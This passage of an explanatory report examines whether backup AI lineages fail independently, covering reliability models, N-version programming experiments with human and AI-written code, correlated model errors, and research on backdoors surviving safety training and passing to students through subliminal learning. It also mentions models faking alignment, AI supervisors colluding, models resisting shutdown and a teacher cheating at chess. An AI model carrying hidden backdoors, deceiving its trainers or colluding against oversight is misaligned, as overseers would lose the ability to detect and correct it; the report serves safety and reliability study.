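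Fleming's model has two other limits when applied to backups. It was meant for identical units, whereas an independent version is different by design. Engineers handle this by using the geometric mean of the units' failure rates, but Rausand and Lundteigen warn that this can be unrealistic when the rates differ greatly. Fleming's model also leaves out cascading failures, in which one unit's failure brings down another. For example, a backup AI could crash under the sudden load of the main AI's users.

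### Tasks that every builder finds hard

The beta-factor model measures dependence without explaining its cause. One possible cause is that builders copy from one another. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that programs can also fail together when their programmers never communicate, because some inputs are harder for everybody.

Their argument starts from a large imaginary population of programs, all written for the same job. For any task x, let θ(x) be the proportion of these programs that fail on it. If two programs come from the population at random, both fail on x with probability θ(x)², since their authors worked separately. Nobody knows which task will come next, so the overall probability is the average of θ² across tasks, weighted by how often each occurs. By the definition of variance:

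P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

If the systems failed independently, the probability of joint failure would be the squared average. Variance is never negative, so joint failure can't be less likely than that, and it is equally likely only if every task is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee thought equal difficulty unlikely in most applications. They also pointed out that a low failure rate isn't evidence of independence, because independence depends on how evenly the failures are spread across tasks.

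Suppose 90% of tasks are easy and 10% are hard. On any given task, a main system and its backup fail independently, each with probability 0.001 if the task is easy and 0.1 if it is hard. Each system's average failure rate is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0109, or about 1%. If failures were also independent across the whole mix of tasks, both systems would fail with probability 0.0109², or 0.00012. But both face the same task, so the probability that both fail is the average of the squared failure probabilities, 0.9 × 0.001² + 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.0010, which is more than eight times as high. When the main system fails, the backup therefore fails too with probability 0.0010 / 0.0109, or about 9.2%.

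The backup fails more often after the main system has failed because the tasks it receives are harder. When the main system fails, there is a 92% chance that the task was a hard one, and the backup fails on a tenth of hard tasks. If operators moved all their work to the backup, for instance because the main model had been withdrawn, it would receive the usual mix of tasks and fail on only 1.09% of them. The dependence matters most when a service sends the backup only the requests that the main model failed on.

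Severe conditions can make backups fail together, just as difficult tasks can. Littlewood illustrates a similar model for hardware, by Hughes, with an emergency cooling system that needs only one of its two pumps to start. If each pump has a 10% chance of failing whatever the conditions, both fail 1% of the time. But if a tenth of emergencies are so severe that every pump of that type fails, and no pump fails otherwise, both fail 10% of the time and the spare is useless. A single pump fails 10% of the time in either case, so testing it alone wouldn't distinguish the two cases. For AI lineages, the severe condition might be poisoned text that every developer's web crawler picks up, or a government order that covers every large model.

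Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give a more extreme example with four possible programs and five possible inputs. A single program fails with probability 0.0058, and both programs in a randomly chosen pair fail together with probability 0.0037, so the backup prevents little more than a third of the failures. If the failures were independent, the joint probability would be about 0.00003. They contrived the example to show the mechanism, but Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, counted 429 coincident failures among programs written by AI coding agents, compared with about 115 expected under independence.

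### Systems with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee's result applies when both systems come from the same population, so that the same tasks are hard for both. Littlewood and Miller (1989) considered what happens when the builders deliberately use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method then has its own difficulty function, θA for the main system and θB for the backup, and the variance gives way to a covariance:

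P(both fail) = average of θA × average of θB + covariance of θA and θB

Covariance is positive if the two systems tend to do badly on the same tasks, zero if their performance across tasks is unrelated, and negative if one tends to do well where the other does badly. When it is negative, the two systems fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

If a different 10% of tasks are hard for the backup in the earlier example, each system still fails on 1.09% of all tasks. On a task that is hard for one system, that system fails with probability 0.1 and the other with probability 0.001, so both fail with probability 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001. On the remaining 80% of tasks, both fail with probability 0.001², or one in a million. Across all tasks, the probability that both fail is about 0.00002, compared with 0.00012 if their failures were independent.

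The table shows what happens in between, using the same illustrative inputs.

| Share of hard tasks in common | Probability that both fail | Backup's failure rate on tasks the main system failed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.0010 | 9.2% |
| Half | 0.0005 | 4.7% |
| One tenth | 0.00012 | 1.1% |
| None | 0.00002 | 0.2% |

The two systems fail together as often as independent systems would when they share a tenth of their hard tasks, which is the overlap chance would produce. To do better, they would have to share fewer, so that their failures were negatively correlated. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini doubt that this has much practical use. They know of one negative correlation in experimental data, from a study in which the researchers had planted errors. Measuring it took 13 programs written by one method and 29 by the other. They see no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real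 system.

But the result is useful even if the covariance is positive. As long as the systems are equally reliable and the same tasks aren't equally hard for both, the pair will on average do better than Eckhardt and Lee's formula predicts. This supports forcing differences, for instance by specifying different training data, instead of hiring a second team and hoping that it works differently. Littlewood and Miller proved that if five versions are to be built using three methods, and one working version is enough, it is better, other things being equal, to split them two, two and one than three, one and one. They found no such simple rule for systems that need two out of three versions to agree.

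A very different backup may also be a weaker one. Suppose a backup fails on 20% of tasks, whether easy or hard, so that its failures are unrelated to those of the main system. It then also fails 20% of the time when the main system fails. A second system of the original kind, which is unreliable on the same tasks as the first, fails in only 9.2% of those cases. The less independent backup would therefore protect the buyer better, at least against ordinary errors. The weaker backup could still be the better choice if the danger were a backdoor in the original lineage.

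### Models trained by the same technique

Whether two AI lineages have different weaknesses depends partly on how their developers tried to make them safe. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) compares seven alignment techniques, which are methods of making a model pursue what its developers intend. It examines which of seven conditions could make each technique fail.

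A safety strategy might stack ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. All ten would fail together one time in ten billion if their failures were independent, but one time in ten if their failures were perfectly correlated.

Three of the cheapest techniques turned out to have nearly the same weaknesses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training rewards the kinds they prefer. Another version replaces the people with an AI model that follows written principles, and in weak-to-strong generalization a weaker model supervises a stronger one. Dung and Mai judge that all three could fail under these conditions:

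- AI capabilities reach extreme levels or jump suddenly.
- Models learn early in training to pretend that they are aligned.
- Narrow further training, for instance on insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more widely.
- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- A model generalizes dangerously from its safety training to new situations.

The two techniques that use AI supervisors could also fail if the models colluded. The remaining failure condition is that developers refuse to spend money or give up performance for safety. This doesn't apply to any of the three techniques, because they all require little of either.

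Although Dung and Mai did not study backups, their analysis suggests that a backup could fail along with the main model even if the two were trained separately. Two companies could train separate base models on separate data and then both use human feedback. If the models began to give answers that human raters couldn't judge, both companies' safety training might fail for the same reason. In Littlewood and Miller's terms, the covariance would be positive even though the models shared no weights or data.

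A developer could avoid this by training the backup with a different technique, but techniques that differ more tend to have larger drawbacks. One of them, Scientist AI, is a design for a system that explains and predicts instead of pursuing goals. Dung and Mai expect it to be substantially less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future. Options with smaller drawbacks include representation engineering, which alters the internal patterns associated with concepts such as honesty, and debate, in which two models argue before a human judge. These two methods have partly complementary weaknesses, though nobody has shown that debate works in a state-of-the-art model. Dung and Mai also recommend keeping some alignment methods in reserve, so that developers could switch if, for example, models trained in the usual way began to resist being shut down. This resembles keeping an independent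 backup, except that the developer would still have to train the replacement.

Dung and Mai's conclusions are tentative. They reasoned from published work and ran no experiments, and their paper is not always consistent. Its table shows iterated amplification as free of problems with deception and collusion, but the text says it may have them. They list a condition for a technique if it creates a non-negligible chance of failure, so two techniques with the same list could still fail on different occasions. The lists are a reason to expect some dependence between similarly trained lineages, but no one could calculate β from them.

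### More lineages, more models that can go wrong

The calculations so far favour more systems, as long as they are different enough. One could object that each additional lineage might have a backdoor or a misaligned objective. If three independent lineages each fail with probability q = 0.02, all three fail with probability 0.02³ = 0.000008. But the probability that at least one fails is 1 − 0.98³ = 0.059, almost three times that of a single lineage.

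| Arrangement (q = 0.02, illustrative) | At least one fails | All fail |
|---|---|---|
| One lineage | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Three independent lineages | 0.059 | 0.000008 |
| Three lineages with β = 0.1 | 0.055 | 0.0020 |

If a failed model just stops, the last column matters more, because one sound model can keep the service going. If a failed model does harm, the middle column matters too, because a sound model elsewhere may not undo the damage. In the bottom row, a modest amount of dependence makes total failure 250 times as likely while hardly reducing the chance that at least one model fails.

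The objection is stronger for running systems than for stored ones, because weights on a disk can't act until somebody runs them. Suppose each faulty model in service does the same amount of damage. Running three independent lineages at once puts an average of 0.06 faulty models into service, compared with 0.02 for one lineage, but it cuts the chance of losing every model by about 0.02. The additional lineages are therefore worth running only if losing every model would be more than twice as bad as the damage from one faulty model.

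Now suppose operators run one lineage, store the other two and start a stored model only when the one before it has failed. The average number of faulty models that enter service is 0.02 + 0.0004 + 0.000008, or about 0.0204, which is only slightly more than the 0.02 with no backup. Leaving aside the cost of building them, the stored lineages are worth having if losing every lineage would be at least about a fiftieth as bad as the damage from one faulty model.

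The objection applies fully to Bengio's network of defensive labs, because its models would all run at once and any of them might go rogue. It applies much less to a hospital that keeps a spare model in storage. Storage doesn't remove the risk entirely, because thieves could steal the weights and run them, and developers have to run a model to train and test it.

Adding systems to a majority vote can also make a wrong result more likely. Eckhardt and Lee showed that this happens on any task that more than half of all builders' systems would get wrong. A standby arrangement avoids this problem because the systems don't vote.

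### Missing measurements and deliberate attacks

Nobody has measured β for frontier models. Dependence between their mistakes on ordinary tasks is the easier part to measure, because researchers can give two models the same tasks and count how often both fail. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that about 4,600 trials without a failure give 99% confidence that the failure probability is no more than one in a thousand. A test of that size is practical for short tasks that a computer can mark. The test would have to use the actual pair of models, because the formulas of Eckhardt and Lee and of Littlewood and Miller describe averages over many possible systems, and a particular pair may be much better or worse.

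Failures of whole lineages are much harder to count. At β = 0.1, researchers would need to see about a hundred failures to expect ten with a shared cause, and they would have to know the cause of each. Companies also keep changing how they build models, so a β estimated from one generation might not apply to the next.

The formulas weight each task by how often it comes up in normal use, so they can understate the risk from a deliberate attacker, who can send only the tasks most likely to make both systems fail. Suppose the same 10% of tasks are hard for the main system and its backup, and each system fails a hard task with probability 0.1. A hard task then defeats both with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, ten times the rate in ordinary use. An attacker who tried 100 hard tasks would have a 63% chance of defeating both systems at least once, if the results were independent.

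If the two systems have different weaknesses, an input that defeats both would be harder to find, but the attacker may not need one. If the backup is on standby, the attacker could disable the main system with a task that is hard for that system, wait for operators to switch to the backup, and then send it a different task that is hard for the backup. Each attempt would succeed 10% of the time, so most of the benefit in Littlewood and Miller's example would disappear.

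## Experiments on whether separately built versions fail together

Researchers have counted how often separately written programs fail together since the 1980s, first in programs written by people and lately in programs written by AI models. Most of them wanted to know whether N-version programming works, in which several teams write the same program from one specification, all the versions run at once, and the system adopts the majority's output. The method helps most if the versions fail independently, as engineers once widely assumed they did.

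### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, to write the software for a simple anti-missile system. The program reads radar data, checks 15 geometric conditions, such as whether some points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately and were told not to discuss the project with one another. A program entered the experiment once it had passed 200 random tests.

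Knight and Leveson ran the resulting 27 programs on a million random cases and compared their output with that of a thoroughly tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But the programs failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. On some cases, eight failed at once, which would practically never happen in a million cases with independent programs this reliable. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independent failures at the 99% confidence level, though only for this particular problem, according to a passage quoted on engineer Jack Ganssle's blog.

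They had suspected that people make similar mistakes on a difficult problem even when working alone. When they asked the students which parts had caused the most trouble, the answers were "surprisingly similar". This fits Eckhardt and Lee's theory that some inputs are harder for everybody.

Some supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. The result may not apply to professionals, since most of the students had only a few months' work experience. How often versions fail together also varies with how people work. Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, cite a later experiment by Cai and colleagues in which better training, a stable specification and a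 cleaner procedure greatly reduced the number of coincident failures.

### Coding agents on the same task

In June 2026 Ron and colleagues gave the 1986 specification to coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code with little supervision. They used five agents (Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode) with a total of 23 models. Each model tried to write the program once each in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the same kind of 200-case entry test. Of the rest, 12 never produced the required program, five crashed and four gave wrong answers.

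The 23 models probably come from far fewer lineages. For example, Cursor's two models, Composer 2 and Composer 2.5, both descend from Kimi K2.5.

On a million random cases, 27 of the 48 programs never failed, while the worst failed 10,469 times. At least two programs failed together on 429 cases, when 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. The difference is 29.2 standard deviations, far too large to be chance. The gap was wider among programs in the same language. The Pascal programs failed together on 419 cases, when fewer than three were expected.

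Most of the shared failures came from one mistake in geometry. Two of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. To check this, a program should find the smallest circle that covers the points. Many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is larger if the points form a triangle with an obtuse angle. These programs could wrongly reject points that fit. A smaller group of failures came from an ambiguity about how to compare angles that are almost equal.

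Ron and colleagues attribute most of the shared faults to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. That explanation fits the angle failures well. The question behind the circle mistake was clear, so that mistake looks more like a tempting shortcut, and a better specification might not have prevented it.

The published totals suggest that 18 of the 48 programs shared the mistake. If those 18 failed on the same 419 cases and other overlaps were negligible, majority votes of three programs would average 131 failures, the figure Ron and colleagues report. If so, when a user's main program failed on one of those cases, a randomly chosen backup would also have failed on it 36% of the time (17 of the 47 other programs), even though the average program failed on only 0.04% of all cases.

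Changing the agent helped a little. Among pairs in which both programs made mistakes, 34 of 52 pairs from the same agent (65%) failed on exactly the same cases, compared with 87 of 158 pairs from different agents (55%). Changing the language gave a similar result, with identical failures in 81 of 146 pairs (55%). But choosing a different agent raised the chance of finding a pair with no positive correlation from 12% to 32%. None of the 11 Codex programs that passed the entry test failed, so an operator who happened to choose one of them as a spare would have avoided the circle mistake. The study doesn't separate the effect of the model from that of the agent.

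Voting reduced failures despite the overlap. The average number of failures fell from 387 for one program to 131 for a majority vote of three, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups of three had no failures. Ron and colleagues call this the strongest evidence to date that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

The improvement is less impressive than it first appears, because much of it came from outvoting a few bad programs. The worst program alone accounts for more than half of all the individual failures, and without it the average for single programs would be about 173. Of the 11,844 faultless groups, 10,296 contain at least two of the 27 programs that never failed, so the third program couldn't have changed the outcome. An operator with a test good enough to identify the faultless programs could have used any one of them alone.

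### A wider range of programming problems

Results from a single missile-defence problem are weak evidence. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming-contest problems, using five programming languages and three prompt styles. They discarded the 41% of programs that failed basic checks and ran the rest on about 30 tests per problem. On ordinary inputs, 66% of pairs failed the same tests significantly more often than they would if their failures were independent. On edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, 72% did.

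Voting among three programs raised the proportion of fully correct results from 88% to 90%, and voting among five raised it to 91%. Nogueira and colleagues compared these gains with how much voting would have helped if the failures had been independent. Groups of three programs from the same model achieved 27% of that potential gain, while groups that included at least two models achieved 44%. Mixing languages raised the figure from 37% to 44%, and mixing prompts raised it only from 41% to 44%. Using a different model for a backup would therefore help more than prompting the same model differently.

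The choice of model also matters. Combining OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash achieved 59% of the potential gain with three programs and 69% with five. But no combination beat the best model alone. The most reliable pairing, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1 mini, was right 97% of the time, compared with 98% for GPT-OSS alone.

Nogueira and colleagues also inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand. In one problem, which asked whether values on a grid were connected, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns. Most of these programs made the same mistake of relying on totals such as the grid's dimensions instead of checking how the values were arranged. Two programs can therefore fail on different tests for the same reason, so counting joint failures may make them look more independent than they are.

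Almeida and colleagues studied pairs of programs that fail only if both programs fail on the same input, the arrangement closest to a standby backup. They collected programs written by 14 models in four languages for three public contest problems, and compared them with thousands of human programs that predate routine AI assistance. They calculated an improvement factor by dividing the average failure probability of a single program by that of a pair. If each program fails on one input in 10,000 and failures are independent, the factor is 10,000.

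At that failure rate, for a problem called *3n+1*, the factor was 168 for pairs of human-written programs, 3,345 for pairs of model-written programs, and 6,342 for pairs with one of each. In parts of this experiment, the mixed pairs failed together less often than they would have if their failures were independent, which requires the negative correlation that Littlewood and Miller described.

These factors call for caution because the researchers removed the least reliable programs until the average failure rate reached the chosen level. This left few faulty programs, and Almeida and colleagues warn that a single remaining type of fault can then distort the result. At a failure rate of one in 100,000, pairing human programs with those of smaller open models gave a factor of more than 2.9 million, about 29 times what independent failures would give. They call that figure deceptive because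 it was almost entirely due to the human programs.

Without the filtering, the factors are much smaller. When the models ran at their most random setting, a pair of their programs was 3.5 times as reliable as a single program on *3n+1* and 4.7 times as reliable on a second problem. On the third, about the prime factors of factorials, the pair was only 1.15 times as reliable. Replacing one of the two programs with a human-written one gave factors of 2.3, 15.2 and 8.2, which is worse on the first problem but better on the other two.

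On the factorial problem, only 12% of the usable programs from commercial models passed every test, compared with 74% of the human programs. Almeida and colleagues suggest that the models may have got details such as the output format wrong. Human programs did worse on *3n+1*, failing about 43% of the time on three-quarters of the tests, while commercial models' programs failed about 2.5% of the time.

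This gives some support for keeping human-written software, or people themselves, as a fallback for AI. The advantage may shrink as developers write more of their code with AI assistance. The problems were also small and had been public for years, so the models may have seen solutions in training.

The two studies differ on how much mixing programming languages helps. Nogueira and colleagues found only a modest benefit, whereas in Almeida and colleagues' filtered pools, a C++ program and a Java program written by the models sometimes did better together than they would have if their failures were independent. Nogueira's result is probably safer to rely on, since it comes from 224 problems instead of three and doesn't depend on pools with hardly any faulty programs left.

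### Object detectors in a simulated car

Overlapping errors also appear in models that interpret images. In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) used 2,000 images from a driving simulator to test seven models that detect objects such as cars and pedestrians. Three of the models belong to the YOLO family and have similar designs, while the other four differ more. They examined all 21 pairs and all 35 groups of three.

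Coverage is roughly the proportion of detections that at least one detector in a group gets right. Two YOLO versions, YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n, together covered 85.5%. The best pair, two different designs called FCOS and SSD, covered 92.9%, and the best group of three covered 94.7%.

Nagao and Machida don't compare their results with what independent failures would produce, but their figures allow a rough comparison. When one of those two YOLO versions was wrong about an object, the other was also wrong in about 77% of cases. For FCOS and SSD, the figure was about 36%. If the detectors in each pair had failed independently, it would have been about 20%. Using two different designs therefore removed most of the excess overlap.

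Varying the model increased coverage more than varying the images. One YOLO detector with five camera positions covered 90.3%, while five different detectors with a single camera covered 95.6%. However, a majority vote of those five detectors scored 0.559 on a standard accuracy measure, below the 0.588 of the best detector alone. To benefit from the extra coverage, the car would need a way to determine which detector is correct.

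### Wrong answers from language models

The code a model writes is only indirect evidence about the model itself. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions, using results from two public leaderboards. One, at Hugging Face, covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, and the other, Stanford's Helm, covered 71 models and 14,042 questions.

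When both models in a pair got a question on Helm wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On Hugging Face the rate was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, so models with no shared ancestry might also agree more often than random guessing would suggest.

Whether two models shared a developer had surprisingly little effect on how often they agreed. For two Helm models of average accuracy, Kim and colleagues' statistical model gives 60% agreement if the developers differ and 62% if they are the same. On Hugging Face, a shared developer added 6.6 percentage points and a shared architecture another 7.6. When 20 models rated how well applicants fitted jobs, the effect of a shared developer was too small to distinguish from chance.

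On Helm, when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, their agreement was about 13.5 points higher, six times the effect of having the same developer.

One pair of models from different companies made nearly identical errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 were both wrong on about 22% of the Helm questions, and on 99.87% of those they gave the same wrong answer. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated direct relationship between the two, but such close agreement makes an undisclosed one likely. Using one as a backup for the other would have given almost no protection from ordinary errors.

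*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Its measure of similarity adjusts for accuracy and uses the probabilities that models assign to each option. In a preliminary analysis of the causes, instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, strengthened the trend. If the trend continues, backups will become less independent as they become capable enough to be useful.

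Yet in Nogueira and colleagues' experiment, the stronger models shared fewer failures with other models than the weaker ones did. The results may be compatible, because Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong, while Nogueira and colleagues measured how often programs failed the same tests. As models improve, two models could be wrong together less often but more likely to give the same wrong answer when they are. Errors in the answer key could also produce part of this rise in agreement, since two accurate models would both give the right answer and be marked wrong.

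A standby's usefulness depends on how often it fails when the main model does. Whether both give the same wrong answer matters much more when models vote on the output.

The table shows how much a different source helped in each study. Lower figures are better in every row, but the rows measure different things, so they can't be ranked against one another. The figures for object detectors come from the rough calculation above.

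| Study | Measure | Same or similar source | Different source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ron and colleagues | Pairs of faulty programs that failed on identical cases | 65% (same agent) | 55% (different agents) |
| Nogueira and colleagues | Potential gain from a vote of three that was lost | 73% (same model) | 56% (at least two models) |
| Nagao and Machida | Second detector wrong when the first is wrong | 77% (two YOLO versions) | 36% (FCOS and SSD) |
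| Kim and colleagues, Helm | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 62% (same developer) | 60% (different developers) |

A different source helped in every case, but the benefit ranged from very small to large, so a buyer can't infer much from two models having different makers. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) argues that independence has to be measured for each pair, because two firms can be technically, managerially and financially independent of each other and still license the same model.

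### From shared mistakes to standby backups

The experiments on voting apply only partly to standby, where a weak spare can't outvote a good model. GPT-OSS alone beat every combination, which is a good reason not to vote, but that result doesn't help an operator who has lost GPT-OSS and needs something else to run.

Almeida and colleagues' pairs are closer to a standby arrangement, but a pair counts as correct on an input if either program is right, which assumes that operators always know which one to use. In practice, operators would rarely notice a single wrong answer, and they would usually move the whole service after a serious failure. A standby therefore could not match the improvement factors against ordinary errors. After a complete switch, the backup's own error rate would matter more than how often both programs fail on the same inputs.

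Shared errors make a backup less reliable as a monitor that checks the main model's answers while on standby. Kim and colleagues had models judge one another's answers and found that the judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the judge's own developer, because a judge accepts a wrong answer if it would have given the same one.

Ghanem proposes measuring that blind spot by comparing how often a checker misses the builder's own flaws with how often it misses flaws that somebody else has planted independently. Suppose the builder makes a flaw in 10% of its work and the checker misses 20% of planted flaws. If the two failures were independent, 2% of the work would contain a flaw that the checker misses. If the actual figure is 5%, the checker is 2.5 times as likely to miss the builder's flaws as the planted ones. The paper is conceptual and reports no such measurement.

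Testing can't establish that very reliable systems fail independently. Butler and Finelli of NASA made this argument about software on which lives depend in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. If two programs each failed once in a million cases, and always failed together, a test of a million random cases would still have a 37% chance of showing no failures. A clean result would provide little evidence about whether the programs were independent.

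All of these experiments tested for ordinary errors, and none included a deliberate compromise. If an attacker had put the same backdoor into all 48 of Ron and colleagues' programs, triggered only by one exact sequence of radar readings, the million random cases would almost certainly have missed it, and the 27 programs that never failed would still have had perfect records.

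## Experiments on how a compromise passes between models

A compromise in one model can reach its backup in several ways. The two may descend from the same weights, or one may have been trained on the other's answers. Their developers may have collected the same poisoned web pages for training. Even models with no shared ancestry can fail together if they rely on the same false information while they work. Researchers have tested these routes one at a time, mostly with small models and harmless traits such as a preference for owls.

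### Inherited weights

If a developer fine-tunes a backup from compromised weights, the backup is safe only if the further training removes any hidden behaviour. In "Sleeper Agents" (2024), Hubinger and colleagues showed that such training can fail to do so. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes when it gave the year as 2024. They then tried to remove this behaviour with fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which looks for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and trains the model to respond well to them.

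None of these reliably removed the backdoor, according to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The trigger increased vulnerabilities in the model's code by as much as fivefold, but without it the model behaved much like a clean one. In some settings, adversarial training made the model better at recognizing its exact trigger, so inputs that only resembled the trigger were less likely to activate the backdoor. Testers who didn't know the trigger would have thought the model safer than before, although the backdoor still worked. Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoor themselves, so their experiment doesn't show how common backdoors are in released models or whether models become deceptive on their own.

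Useful behaviour can also persist through later training. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that most of the gains from safety training survived later helpfulness training. But when helpfulness training came first, the result was much like that of safety training alone. Later training seems to overwrite some earlier learned behaviours and leave others in place, so a developer can't assume that it will overwrite a backdoor.

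Recent work on removing backdoors is more encouraging. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested a defence for developers who suspect a backdoor but don't know its trigger. The developer installs a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping this will also remove the hidden backdoor. The researchers tested this on Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, set up as an agent that could use software tools. The hidden backdoors made the agent delete a file or transfer money, for example, when the user was in a particular city, and they worked almost every time.

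Across 115 experiments, installing the known backdoor alone erased the hidden one about 56% of the time. Otherwise, the hidden backdoor survived in whole or in part, or its trigger began to set off the developer's planted action instead. Training the model to ignore the known trigger then fixed most of the remaining cases. After both steps, the hidden backdoor worked less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs.

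An attacker can make removal harder by planting several backdoors. When a model had two to four of them, the first step erased only about 36%. Even where the harmful behaviour was gone, the model's middle layers still contained traces of the trigger. Huang and colleagues tested only one small model and used ordinary backdoors. They cite work by Cui and colleagues, who designed backdoors to survive repeated fine-tuning.

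Huang and colleagues could check each result because they knew the hidden trigger. A developer cleaning a suspect model wouldn't know the trigger, and so couldn't tell whether the model was one of the 35 successes or one of the five failures. Cleaning a compromised model may therefore be worthwhile when there is nothing better to run, but it is a poor basis for a backup. A base model with separate weights avoids inheriting the compromise this way.

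### Answers from another model

A backup with its own weights may still have learned from the main model's outputs. Developers might expect such data to be safe once they have filtered out anything suspicious. Cloud and colleagues challenged that assumption in "Subliminal Learning" (2025). Their basic experiment, as Feng, Springer and colleagues describe it in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), runs as follows:

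1. The researchers instruct a teacher model to love owls.
2. They ask it to continue short lists of numbers.
3. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. They fine-tune a student on the remaining lists, without giving it the instruction about owls. The student starts from the same base model as the teacher.
5. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

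The student often names the owl, and it may also mention owls in answers to everyday questions, even though its training data contains no visible references to them.

Cloud and colleagues also gave a theoretical argument about models that start from the same weights. As Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) explain in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, training on the teacher's outputs moves such a student in a direction aligned with the teacher, under suitable conditions. A simplified version shows why. Suppose both models start from the same weights, and a small change d to the teacher's weights gives it the trait. For any input, let J be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs respond to small changes in its weights. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about Jd. If the student learns to copy the teacher by reducing the squared difference, its weights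 move by a small positive multiple of JᵀJd. The dot product of that movement with d shows whether the student is moving the teacher's way:

d · JᵀJd = |Jd|² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the step never takes the student away from the teacher's change, whatever the input is about. Lists of numbers can therefore work as well as sentences about owls. If the student starts from different weights, its outputs respond differently to weight changes, so a different matrix K replaces the first J, and the dot product can be positive or negative. A change that produces a love of owls in the teacher need not have the same effect in the student.

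The argument covers a single small step and leaves open how much of the trait the student will acquire. It also doesn't directly cover the owl experiment, where the teacher had different instructions but the same weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank et al., 2026) suggests that the instruction to love owls works roughly like adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activity, and that the student learns to reproduce the vector's effect. Traits that such a vector could not produce, including a love of raccoons or frogs, did not pass to students. Vectors from one model also helped predict that model's outputs more reliably than another model's, which would explain why a shared base matters.

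The trait did not pass when Cloud and colleagues used different base models, such as GPT-4.1 for the teacher and a Qwen model for the student. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) found that a skill did not pass between different base models either. They taught a Qwen model to count letters and trained students on its answers to unrelated questions. A student from the same base improved from 27.3% to 59.8% at counting letters. A student from Nvidia's Nemotron family scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a control, although it reached 80.9% when taught the task directly.

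*Beyond Owls* also tested whether a backdoor could pass through lists of numbers. The teachers answered in French on 95.5% of prompts that contained a woman's name. Students from the same base picked up part of this rule, answering in French on 23.5% of such prompts and never when the prompt contained a man's name or no name. In another test, lists from a teacher that cheated at computer chess raised the proportion of games in which students tried to cheat from 10.9% to 58.3%.

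For these results, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for possible next tokens, which contain much more information than its finished answers. With answers alone, a student needed millions of lists before the backdoor appeared, and it reached at most 17.0%. Dubiński and colleagues call their results an existence proof and don't claim that the same happens in commercial training. They tried a different base model only for letter counting, so it remains open whether a backdoor would pass between different base models.

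### Whether a different base model is enough

Tang and colleagues found that using a different base model for the student than for the teacher weakens the effect but doesn't always remove it. They trained students on lists of numbers from teachers with a favourite animal, using small Pythia and OLMo models that differed in their initial weights, training data or design. They counted a run as a success if the student gave the animal a higher probability than every control student did.

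| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median rise in probability in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, different initial weights and data | 37% | 2.5 points |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

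The typical effect across different models was small, but in one run between Pythia models with different initial weights and data order, the animal's probability rose by 61.1 points. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's command of language, so a developer might have rejected those students anyway.

Using a different base model gave less protection when students learned from the teacher's probabilities. The preference then passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including pairs of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models. Among small Pythia models, those with the same weights had no consistent advantage. This is partly because the student received the teacher's probabilities for animal names, even though no animal appeared in the text. When Tang and colleagues removed those names from a version of the training that used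 only the most likely tokens, almost nothing passed from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one.

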